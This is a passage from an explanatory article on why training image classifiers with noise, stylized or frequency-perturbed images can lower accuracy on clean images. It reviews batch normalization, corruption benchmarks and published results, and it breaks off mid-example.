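# The clean-accuracy cost of training image classifiers on corrupted, stylized or frequency-perturbed images, and how to reduce it

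## What are corruption-style augmentation, clean accuracy and batch normalization?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "airplane". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numbers, called weights, learned from labelled examples. A network that does well on sharp, well-lit photographs often fails on the same photographs once fog, blur or sensor noise has degraded them. One remedy is corruption-style augmentation, which means training on images altered by noise, style transfer or frequency perturbation while keeping their original labels. The network usually becomes more reliable on degraded pictures and often a little less accurate on ordinary ones. Because that loss is frequently only one or two percentage points, and sometimes zero, its measured size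 depends a good deal on how one defines and measures it.

### Training on mini-batches

For each image the network computes one raw score per class, $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as predicted probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss compares those with the label $y$:

$$q_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}, \qquad L = -\sum_j y_j \log q_j$$

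The label usually has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class (Hanada, 2026, lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The cross-entropy loss then depends only on the probability predicted for the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. A softened label moves part of the 1 to other classes. Because cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the label, the best possible prediction under a softened label gives the correct class a probability below 1.

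Computing the loss over a whole dataset before every weight adjustment would be slow, so engineers draw a random group of images, called a mini-batch, average its loss, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all tiny, in ten classes. With 128 images per batch, 200 epochs take roughly 78,000 adjustments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network classifies correctly.

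Data augmentation enlarges the training set by adding altered versions of its images. In Hanada's example, the only white animals in a set of cat and dog photographs are dogs, so a network can learn the accidental rule "white means dog". Adding recoloured cats breaks that rule. Mirror flips and random crops, the mildest alterations, are so routine that "clean" training nearly always includes them, and a model "without augmentation" in this literature is usually trained with flips and crops only.

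### Three ways to alter an image

In the formulas below, pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The simplest alteration is additive Gaussian noise. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, drew a strength $s$ at random between 0 and a ceiling $\sigma$, added an independent random number to every pixel, and clipped the result back into range:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2), \quad s \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[0, \sigma]$$

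They set $\sigma$ to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.4 on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The average noise strength is half of $\sigma$, and some images are almost unchanged. Applying a fixed strength of $\sigma$ to every image adds more noise on average, so the same $\sigma$ can mean different amounts of noise in different papers.

Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of another picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet picture the style of a painting drawn at random from a set of 79,434. They used a method called AdaIN, which takes the picture's internal features in a neural network, replaces the mean and variance of each feature channel with those of the painting, and decodes the result into a new image. Brushstrokes replace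 textures such as fur or brickwork, while the outline of the object, and therefore its label, mostly survives. To check that the original texture was gone, they trained networks that can combine evidence only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network placed the correct class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time when trained and tested on stylized images.

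The last family works on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped waves, of which the broad ones carry gradual changes of light and the narrow ones carry fine grain. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, added a single wave of frequency $f$ and direction $\omega$ to each colour channel $c$ of a picture. At pixel position $(h, w)$ the wave and the altered channel are

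$$A_{f,\omega}(h,w) = R \sin\bigl(2\pi f (h\cos\omega + w\sin\omega - \pi/4)\bigr), \qquad x'_c = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_c + s_c A_{f_c,\omega_c})$$

The constant $R$ gives every wave the same total energy. Vaish and colleagues drew the frequency and direction uniformly from their ranges and the strength $s_c$ from an exponential distribution, so strong waves are rare. The augmented image looks like a photograph seen through a coloured grating. Gaussian noise, by comparison, disturbs all frequencies.

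For any alteration, one must also choose a mixing ratio, the share of training images, or of the training loss, that comes from altered rather than clean images. Vaish and colleagues averaged the loss on their ordinary training images with the loss on the wave-altered copies, a ratio of one half. Yin and colleagues added noise to every image, a ratio of one.

Some methods add a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different predictions on different versions of one picture. The usual choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), the average distance of $k$ predicted distributions $p_1, \dots, p_k$ from their mean $\bar p$:

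$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_j p_{i,j} \log \frac{p_{i,j}}{\bar p_j}$$

If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the clean picture, but 0.5 each on the noisy one, the JSD is about 0.10. The JSD is zero when the predictions agree, even if both are wrong, so training also uses the cross-entropy loss.

### Batch normalization

Many image networks contain layers whose output for one picture depends, during training, on the other pictures in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced them in *Batch Normalization* and reported that a strong ImageNet model reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Researchers still debate why the method helps. The arithmetic is simple. A network's intermediate results come in channels, each a grid of numbers that responds to some pattern in the picture. For one channel, with values $x_1, \dots, x_m$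 across the batch and across all positions in the grid, a batch normalization (BN) layer computes a mean and a variance, standardizes, and rescales:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i, \qquad v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each channel has its own scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which the network learns like its other weights. They let the layer undo the standardization where that lowers the loss.

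At test time a prediction should depend on its own picture alone, so the layer swaps the batch's mean and variance for running statistics, averages accumulated over the training batches:

$$y = \gamma\, \frac{x - \mu_{\text{run}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{run}} + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

For example, suppose a batch has the values 2 and 4 in some channel, and $\gamma = 2$, $\beta = 5$. The batch mean is 3 and the variance 1, so during training the value 4 becomes $2 \times 1 + 5 = 7$. If the running mean is 3.5 and the running variance 1, the same 4 becomes $2 \times 0.5 + 5 = 6$ at test time. The running statistics are computed from the activations that pass through the layer during training, and the loss doesn't adjust them directly. When batches mix clean and altered images, these statistics describe the mixture, which is one suspected cause of the drop in clean accuracy.

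Layer normalization, introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016), computes the mean and variance over all the units of a layer separately for each example, so the other examples in the batch don't affect the result. It keeps a learned scale and shift but needs no running statistics, and it performs the same calculation in training and at test time.

Auxiliary normalization, as in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), gives a network a second set of BN layers used only for altered images. The auxiliary branch, which uses these layers, shares all other weights with the main branch. Testing uses the main branch.

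### Measuring accuracy on degraded images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard tests, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 degraded versions of the set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The corruptions are the same for every network, whereas an adversarial example is a small change chosen to fool a particular one. Corruption accuracy is the average accuracy over all the degraded versions. Vaish and colleagues call it "robustness accuracy" and call clean accuracy "standard accuracy".

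For ImageNet-C most papers report the mean corruption error (mCE) instead. It divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a much older network, because some kinds of damage are harder than others. With $E_{s,c}$ the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

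Take invented figures for fog. If AlexNet errs on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of images at the five severities, its errors sum to 350. A newer network with 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80% sums to 260, and its corruption error for fog is 260/350, or 74.3%. The last step is a plain average. Hendrycks and Dietterich published these fifteen values for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network trained on clean images:

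| Group | Corruption errors of ResNet-50 (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 | 245 |
| Blur | defocus 75, glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 | 322 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 | 276 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 | 310 |

The total is 1,153, and dividing by 15 gives 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7 because the entries in the table are rounded. This means that, averaged over corruptions, ResNet-50's error is about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that ResNet-50 misclassifies 76.7% of corrupted images.

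A network can also lower its mCE by classifying clean images better. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted clean error to isolate the effect of corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105.0% of AlexNet's figure, which is slightly worse. An average can also combine gains on some corruptions with losses on others. Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise improved performance on high-frequency corruptions but worsened it on fog and contrast.

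Comparisons between papers also need care. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it lists the AlexNet figures it divided by. CIFAR-10-C has no agreed AlexNet baseline, so papers usually report plain error or accuracy there. Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers not to train on the fifteen test corruptions, since that overstates robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen, so part of any gain from training on it comes from having seen a test corruption, and the score on the other fourteen is more informative.

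### The clean-accuracy cost

The clean-accuracy cost of an augmentation is a difference between two models that ought to be alike in everything else:

$$\text{cost} = \text{clean accuracy without it} - \text{clean accuracy with it}$$

The cost can be negative, meaning that clean accuracy improves. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet and reached 76.13%. Training on ordinary and stylized images together gave 74.59%, a cost of 1.54 points. Further training of the second model on ordinary images alone raised its accuracy to 76.72%, an apparent gain of 0.59 points over the baseline. But the baseline had no such extra stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the stylized images and how much from the extra training.

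The measured drop in clean accuracy can depend as much on the choice of baseline as on the augmentation. Merchant and colleagues report 93.2% on CIFAR-10 for a small network trained with Gaussian noise. In one table, the same network trained with only flips and crops scores 93.8%, so noise lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. In another table, a row with the same description lists 94.9%, which makes the drop 1.7 points, nearly three times as large. The second baseline may well include Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a square of the image, because 94.9% is also the figure they report for Cutout elsewhere.

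Training length also affects the comparison between clean and augmented training. Altered images are harder to fit, so a schedule that suits clean images may stop before the augmented model has caught up, while a very long schedule may let the clean model overfit. The usual compromise is to train both models for the same number of epochs, but this does not guarantee equal computation. The two-branch method of Merchant and colleagues processes two copies of every batch, so they ran a control with RandAugment, a strong standard augmentation. Accuracy was 95.8% with either one or two copies per batch, which rules out the doubled batch as the source of their gains in that setting.

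Measured differences in clean accuracy are also partly due to chance. Two runs of an identical recipe start from different random weights and end at different accuracies. Merchant and colleagues averaged ten runs for each CIFAR result and still reported uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.3 points for their main method, and a single run is at least as uncertain. The choice of test images adds more noise. On a 10,000-image test set, a drop of 0.6 points is 60 images, and an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about 0.24 points from this source alone, although two models tested on the same images share part of that error. A drop of 0.2 points, measured from one run of each model, is therefore hard to tell from zero.

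## How much clean accuracy is lost, and when is none lost?

Published changes in clean accuracy range from a loss of 26 points to a gain of almost ten, and the same method can lose accuracy on one dataset and gain it on another. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) reports the clean accuracy of networks trained with five augmentation methods on four datasets.

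Of the five methods, only style augmentation is strictly corruption-style. It repaints each picture in a random style. DeepAugment randomly alters the internal values of an image-to-image network, for example by setting some to zero or flipping their sign, and then passes the picture through the network. PixMix blends the picture with patterns from unrelated images. AugMix runs the picture through several random chains of simple operations and blends the results with the original. RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen operations at a set strength.

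The table gives the clean-accuracy cost in percentage points, with gains as negative numbers. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Dataset | Plain accuracy (%) | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | Style augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.48 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 2.62 | 4.43 | 15.13 |
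| tinyImageNet | 64.74 | −0.34 | −5.35 | −2.23 | −4.76 | 14.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.25 | −5.35 | −5.52 | −5.50 | 9.33 | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.82 | −5.58 | −9.38 | −9.86 | 15.57 | 26.06 |

Every method lost clean accuracy on ImageNet, though AugMix lost almost none. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gained accuracy on all three smaller datasets. DeepAugment gained accuracy on tinyImageNet but lost a lot on both CIFAR datasets.

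### The training recipes behind the table

Yoo and Yoon largely copied AugMix's training recipe but changed its length. On CIFAR they trained a 40-layer network, WideResNet-40-2, for 200 epochs instead of 100. On ImageNet and tinyImageNet they trained the smaller ResNet-18 for 50 epochs instead of ResNet-50 for 90. Altered images take longer to fit, so the longer CIFAR schedule helps the augmented networks and the shorter ImageNet schedule hurts them. These changes may explain some of the contrast between the rows.

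The ImageNet row also comes from a single run per method, whereas the others average three. AugMix's accuracy drop of 0.15 points is 75 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. An accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of test images alone, so this drop is indistinguishable from zero. RandAugment's drop of 0.63 points is probably real, but a second run could easily change it by a few tenths. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to guess the initial learning rate for ResNet-18, which Yoo and Yoon give as 0.01 in one part of their appendix and 0.1 in another.

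The CIFAR gains should be discounted more. The plain accuracy of 90.25% on CIFAR-10 is low, since Merchant and colleagues reached 93.8% with a small network trained with only flips and crops. Yoo and Yoon do not state whether their plain CIFAR networks used flips and crops. If they used neither, part of the five-to-ten-point gain comes from showing the network varied pictures, which flips and crops also do with almost no extra computation. Measured against 93.8%, AugMix's 95.60% would be a gain of 1.8 points instead of 5.35, but the two figures come from different networks, so the comparison only indicates how much the baseline could matter.

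### Covering the neighbourhood of an image

Yoo and Yoon explain the differences between methods by how densely each one fills the space close to the original picture. Their argument starts from the observation that a small change $\delta$ to the pixels can have the same effect on the output as some small change $\Delta$ to the weights:

$$f(x+\delta;\theta) = f(x;\theta+\Delta)$$

For small changes, the network is almost linear and the equation becomes $J_x\delta = J_\theta\Delta$, where $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ are the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels and the weights. Every pixel change $\delta$ up to a given size then has a matching weight change $\Delta$ of limited size.

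Suppose that an augmentation can produce any picture within some distance $\gamma_A$ of the original. A network that classifies all of those pictures correctly must also tolerate the matching changes to its weights. Its loss therefore stays low in a whole region around the trained weights, which researchers call a flat minimum. Yoo and Yoon combine this with an earlier result on flat minima to bound the error on test data:

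$$E_{\text{test}} < \hat{E}_{\text{aug}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{T}) + C(\gamma_A)$$

Here $\hat{E}_{\text{aug}}$ is the training loss on augmented images, $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how far the test distribution $\mathcal{T}$ is from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $C$ shrinks as $\gamma_A$ grows. The test data may be corrupted or clean, so the bound should also apply to clean accuracy.

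To check the theory, the paper measured the share of augmented images that fall within a given pixel distance of their originals. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix images lay within a distance of 0.5, against 3.8% for RandAugment, 0.12% for PixMix, 0.01% for DeepAugment and none for style augmentation. The two methods with the smallest shares are the ones that lost 16 and 26 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

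Among the other methods, coverage is a poor predictor of the change in clean accuracy. PixMix barely covers the neighbourhood on CIFAR-100, yet it gained the most accuracy. On ImageNet, where pixel distances are much larger, 3.2% of AugMix images and 3.1% of DeepAugment images lay within a distance of 50, but AugMix lowered accuracy by 0.15 points and DeepAugment by 4.43. RandAugment covers less of the neighbourhood than PixMix on ImageNet (1.0% against 1.7%) and lost a quarter as much accuracy.

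This may be because the bound limits the error from above without predicting it, and the argument about flat minima requires a network that fits the augmented training set perfectly. A ResNet-18 that classifies 69% of ImageNet correctly after 50 epochs is probably far from that, so $\hat{E}_{\text{aug}}$ is large, and larger for pictures that are harder to classify. Coverage may also be partly a proxy for the mixing ratio. An augmentation that often returns pictures close to the original adds nearly clean images to training, which would protect clean accuracy whatever the shape of the loss. Yoo and Yoon also ran style augmentation at or near full strength on CIFAR and tinyImageNet, which partly explains why none of its pictures there were close to the originals.

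### Clean accuracy against corruption accuracy

Yoo and Yoon describe the link between robustness and clean accuracy as weak, because they found every combination of the two rising and falling. Their judgment also covers adversarial attacks, where the pattern is looser. For corrupted images, their figures suggest a stronger link. Across the twenty pairs of method and dataset in the table above, the change in clean accuracy has a correlation of about 0.87 with the change in corruption accuracy on the matching benchmark, and the two usually moved in the same direction. They label their corruption score mCE but compute it as a plain average of error rates, so it converts directly into corruption accuracy.

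In their example of clean accuracy rising while robustness falls, style augmentation on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 0.34 points and left corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C almost unchanged (up 0.04 points). Robustness fell only under adversarial attack and on a second set of corruptions.

ImageNet is different. Leaving out style augmentation, the methods line up as a trade:

| Method on ImageNet | Clean accuracy lost | Corruption accuracy gained |
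|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| RandAugment | 0.63 | 2.49 |
| PixMix | 2.62 | 7.86 |
| DeepAugment | 4.43 | 12.69 |
| Style augmentation | 15.13 | −6.15 |

PixMix and DeepAugment gained about three points of corruption accuracy for each point of clean accuracy they lost. AugMix lost almost no clean accuracy in this experiment, but it also gained almost no corruption accuracy. This pattern rests on only four numbers, with one run per method, though it matches the usual complaint about robust training better than the CIFAR results do. The overall correlation of 0.87 is largely due to the methods that failed outright and the weak CIFAR baselines, so it should not reassure anyone working at ImageNet scale.

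### Ten runs on stylized images

*BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of how much of such a difference is due to chance, because it repeats each experiment ten times. It compares ResNet-50s trained for 100 epochs with plain training and with seven methods meant to make networks rely less on texture. Plain training reached 73.8% on ordinary ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Training only on Stylized-ImageNet, in which Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph, reached 55.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 17.9 points lower.

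Accuracy across individual runs ranged from 55.2% to 56.7% with stylized training, a spread of 1.5 points, and from 73.5% to 74.0% with plain training, a spread of half a point. These spreads are too small to cast doubt on an 18-point cost, but they would matter a great deal for a cost of one or two points measured from a single run of each model.

Yoo and Yoon's ResNet-18, trained with a different stylization method, reached 54.35%, so accuracy was around 55% with two networks and two stylization methods. When Geirhos and colleagues trained on both ordinary and stylized photographs, clean accuracy fell by only 1.54 points. The proportion of clean to altered images evidently matters, and a later section covers it.

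Kalischek and colleagues also tested DeepAugment by adding its images to the ordinary training set. They used two versions, each with a different image-to-image network to distort the images, which reduced clean accuracy by 0.1 and 1.0 points. Yoo and Yoon found a loss of 4.43 points. The two studies trained different networks for different lengths of time, and may also have used different proportions of clean images, which Yoo and Yoon do not report, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

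Costs this small depend partly on how the final model is chosen. The figures above come from the training epoch with the best validation accuracy. Averaging over the last 30 epochs instead gives DeepAugment costs of 0.5 and 1.4 points and barely changes the cost of stylized training (18.0 points). The baseline may also be weak. Geirhos and colleagues reached 76.13% with a plain ResNet-50, over two points more, and Kalischek and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0001, which is unusually low for this kind of training. A better recipe might improve all the methods similarly, or might improve plain training more.

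Two methods in the comparison scored above plain training on average. SagNet, which alters style inside the network instead of in the pictures, averaged 74.2%, but eight of its ten runs were no better than the best plain run. Debiased training, which restyles each picture with the texture of another training image and splits the label between the two classes, averaged 74.4%. Its ten runs fell between 74.2% and 74.7%, all above the best plain run, so even restyled pictures can give a small gain on full ImageNet, at least when the labels change as well.

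Networks trained on stylized images lost 18 points of clean accuracy, but they classified 58.4% of edge drawings correctly, against 22.6% for plain training, and 70.2% of sketches, against 56.0%. There was no difference on silhouettes. When Kalischek and colleagues compared the methods across all the test sets that none of the methods had trained on, no method beat plain training by a statistically significant margin. They warn that this does not prove the methods equal, because a ranking test has little power with only a handful of test sets.

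### What the average hides

All of these figures average over classes, so they can stay level while accuracy on some classes falls sharply. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found this on ImageNet with routine augmentations such as cropping and colour jittering, and *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the effect for methods that blend training images. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) report drops of up to 20% on individual ImageNet classes. The affected classes often are ambiguous, appear together in one photograph, or differ only in fine detail. Adjusting the augmentation class by class improved accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

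One way to measure how unevenly augmentation affects classes is to compare the accuracy gap between the best and worst class with and without it, as in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024). For example, if class accuracies range from 60% to 95% without augmentation and from 50% to 97% with it, the gap grows from 35 to 47 points, even if the average rises.

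Per-class accuracy on ImageNet is noisy. Each class has 50 test images, so one image changes its accuracy by two points, and the worst of the thousand classes will show a sizeable drop even between two runs of the same recipe. A drop of four or six points in one class therefore means little without repeated runs. A 20-point drop is ten images, which is harder to attribute to chance.

These results are for cropping and colour jittering, so they don't measure what corruption-style augmentation, such as noise or stylization, does to each class. There is some reason to expect a similar pattern, perhaps a stronger one. Kalischek and colleagues point out that texture helps most in fine-grained tasks, where local patterns separate one category from the next. Two dog breeds may have the same outline but different coats, and stylization replaces the coat texture. If that reasoning holds, the 1.54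 points that Geirhos and colleagues lost by adding stylized images would come mostly from such classes and hardly at all from classes like umbrellas.

### Medical images

Outside everyday photographs, the effect on clean accuracy varies with the type of image. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, trained five models per method on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. They measured accuracy and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome, which penalizes misplaced confidence as well as mistakes. On mammograms, training with contrast changes or with AugMix improved scores on high-contrast scans but worsened them on clean ones. On ultrasound, methods combining augmentation with adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and contrast augmentation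 alone overfitted so badly that they left it out of the comparison. On X-rays, methods that trained on adversarial examples, including one that also used AugMix, lost no clean accuracy.

The mammogram study shows its clean results only as plots, without numbers, so the size of the loss in clean accuracy is uncertain. It also tuned the training settings on the plain model and reused them for every other method. This favors plain training, so the true loss on mammograms may be smaller than it looks.

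### When the cost is large, small or negative

Losses of more than ten points in clean accuracy come from training on heavily altered images, with few or no clean ones, when the alteration also destroys information the classifier needs. Training on Stylized-ImageNet alone is the clearest case. DeepAugment on CIFAR-100, with a loss of 15.57 points, looks like another. The method passes images through networks meant for larger ones, and on 32-by-32 images almost nothing it produces stays close to the original.

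When ordinary photographs remain in the training set, training on altered images usually lowers clean ImageNet accuracy by between zero and about two percentage points. Geirhos and colleagues report a loss of 1.54 points, and Kalischek and colleagues report losses of 0.1 and 1.0. Yoo and Yoon report larger losses for PixMix and DeepAugment, possibly because their small network, trained for 50 epochs, had trouble learning from the altered images.

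Gains in clean accuracy are most common on small datasets. The best-controlled comparison comes from Yoo and Yoon, who trained the same ResNet-18 for 50 epochs on both ImageNet and tinyImageNet. DeepAugment lowered clean accuracy by 4.43 points on ImageNet but raised it by 4.76 on tinyImageNet, and RandAugment's effect went from a loss of 0.63 to a gain of 5.35. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, compared with about 1,200 in ImageNet, and a network that can nearly memorize its training set benefits from more varied images. A small network on full ImageNet is more likely to lack capacity than data, and in that case learning the altered images leaves less capacity for the clean ones. TinyImageNet also has smaller images and fewer classes, so the amount of data may not be the whole reason.

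Style augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 14.14 points on tinyImageNet and 15.13 on ImageNet. The shortage of data that turned DeepAugment's loss into a gain did not do the same for style augmentation, which removes texture from the images.

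## Why can correctly labelled altered images make a model worse on ordinary ones?

The losses above are surprising because extra training images with correct labels should help a classifier, or at worst do nothing. One possible cause, which the next section tests, is the running statistics of BN layers when clean and altered images share a batch. Other causes would remain even if normalization were perfect. Enough data would remove some of these, but at least one would persist.

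### Detail that the network stops using

Noise hides fine detail and stylization replaces texture, but fine detail and texture help identify objects in clean photographs. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only the lowest frequencies remained, which left blobs of colour, and reached 50% when only the highest remained, which left almost nothing a person could see. A network that stops using fine detail therefore loses useful information, unless the broad patterns contain the same information.

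To find out which frequencies a trained network depends on, they added one wave at a time to each test picture $X$ and recorded the error rate:

$$X' = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of a single frequency with norm 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with only flips and crops was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Training with Gaussian noise removed much of the sensitivity to high frequencies but made the network slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Against noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the network trained without noise made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. Noise training evidently makes a network rely more on broad patterns. This would explain why it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 90.0% to 71.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% on contrast changes,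 which both mostly disturb low frequencies.

Their clean results measure the accuracy lost to this shift. Each filtered network below had a filter that removed either the finest waves (low-pass) or the broadest (high-pass) from its input images. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of many image operations. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark includes them.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | Cost | ImageNet clean accuracy (%) | Cost |
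|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 96.26 | | 76.23 | |
| Gaussian noise | 93.69 | 2.57 | 74.25 | 1.98 |
| Low-pass filter | 92.35 | 3.91 | 70.82 | 5.41 |
| High-pass filter | 93.78 | 2.48 | 75.00 | 1.23 |
| AutoAugment | 96.93 | −0.67 | 77.25 | −1.02 |

On ImageNet, the low-pass filter kept a square of 45 by 45 frequencies out of 224 by 224, about 4% of them. Removing the other 96%, which carry the fine detail, lowered accuracy by 5.41 points. The 1.98 points lost to noise training are roughly a third of that. The high-pass filter removed less than 1% of the frequencies, the lowest ones, and still lowered accuracy by 1.23 points. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones.

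One experiment trained a network on images with random noise that had the same frequency content as fog. This network was less accurate on real fog than a plain network at every severity, scoring 90.9% instead of 96.1% at the mildest and 46.3% instead of 74.3% at the strongest. The mildest fog barely affected the plain network, which scored 96.3% on clean images, so the five-point drop there suggests that training on this kind of noise hurts clean accuracy too.

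Training on a variety of corruptions seems to reduce the loss of clean accuracy, because a network can't become robust to many kinds of damage by ignoring one frequency band. When Yin and colleagues trained on all the corruptions except one, which they held out for testing, clean accuracy averaged 95.46%. That was a loss of 0.80 points, compared with 2.57 for training on Gaussian noise alone.

All of this is consistent with lost detail as the cause, but noise training changes many things besides the network's use of detail. A better test comes from Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, who made a network less sensitive to fine detail without adding any noise to the images. They added a penalty on the total variation of each channel $x$ of the first layer's output, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring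 positions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{h,w} \bigl(|x_{h+1,w} - x_{h,w}| + |x_{h,w+1} - x_{h,w}|\bigr)$$

The penalty favours smooth outputs. The experiments tested it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix. Some networks were also trained further with noise and blur, which disturb high frequencies, or with contrast changes, which disturb low ones.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
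|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 87.8 | 50.1 |
| AugMix | 88.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix, then contrast changes | 88.2 | 60.9 |
| AugMix, then noise and blur | 86.8 | 67.5 |
| AugMix with smoothness penalty | 85.2 | 64.1 |
| AugMix with smoothness penalty, then noise and blur | 84.0 | 68.5 |

The smoothness penalty alone lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points, although both networks were trained on the same kind of images. Noise and blur lowered it by 1.4 points, and contrast changes, which leave fine detail mostly in place, did not lower it. With about 5,000 test images for 100 ImageNet classes, each accuracy has a standard error of almost half a point, so the 3.0-point drop is reliable and the 1.4-point drop less so. The penalty may also harm the first layer in ways unrelated to fine detail, but its effect is still the strongest evidence that suppressing detail lowers clean accuracy by itself.

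If the problem is missing detail, adding a second network that still uses that detail should restore clean accuracy. Saikia and colleagues averaged the predictions of the last network in the table with those of the contrast-trained one. The pair reached 88.3% on clean images and 74.1% on corrupted ones, while two AugMix networks averaged the same way reached 89.1% and 60.9%, so a clean-accuracy cost of 0.8 points remained. On full ImageNet, with ResNet-50s that also trained on DeepAugment images, the specialized pair reached 77.3% on clean images. An ordinary pair trained with the same two augmentations reached 76.0%, and a single plain network reached 76.1%. The comparison doesn't include a pair of plain networks, which would probably beat a single one, so the true cost on ImageNet is unknown. Running two networks also doubles the computation.

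A network that relies more on a frequency band should lose more accuracy by neglecting it. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to vary with the dataset, training method and architecture. The two points of accuracy that a ResNet-50 loses to noise are therefore a poor guide to other networks. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still supports the same explanation. It argues that a model gains accuracy on the training distribution by using every predictive correlation, including unstable ones, but must give up the unstable ones to be robust. It proposes relying on causal features and judging models by their accuracy when conditions change. That may be the right goal for a deployed system, but it doesn't recover the accuracy lost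 on ordinary images.

### When a correct label leads to the wrong rule

A correctly labelled altered image can make a model worse even when the alteration hides no information. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* using linear regression, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose each input has three features, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them with true weights $\theta^\star = (2, 0, 1)$. The features are uncorrelated, have mean zero, and have variances 1, 10 and 1. A fitted set of weights $\theta$ then has the clean error

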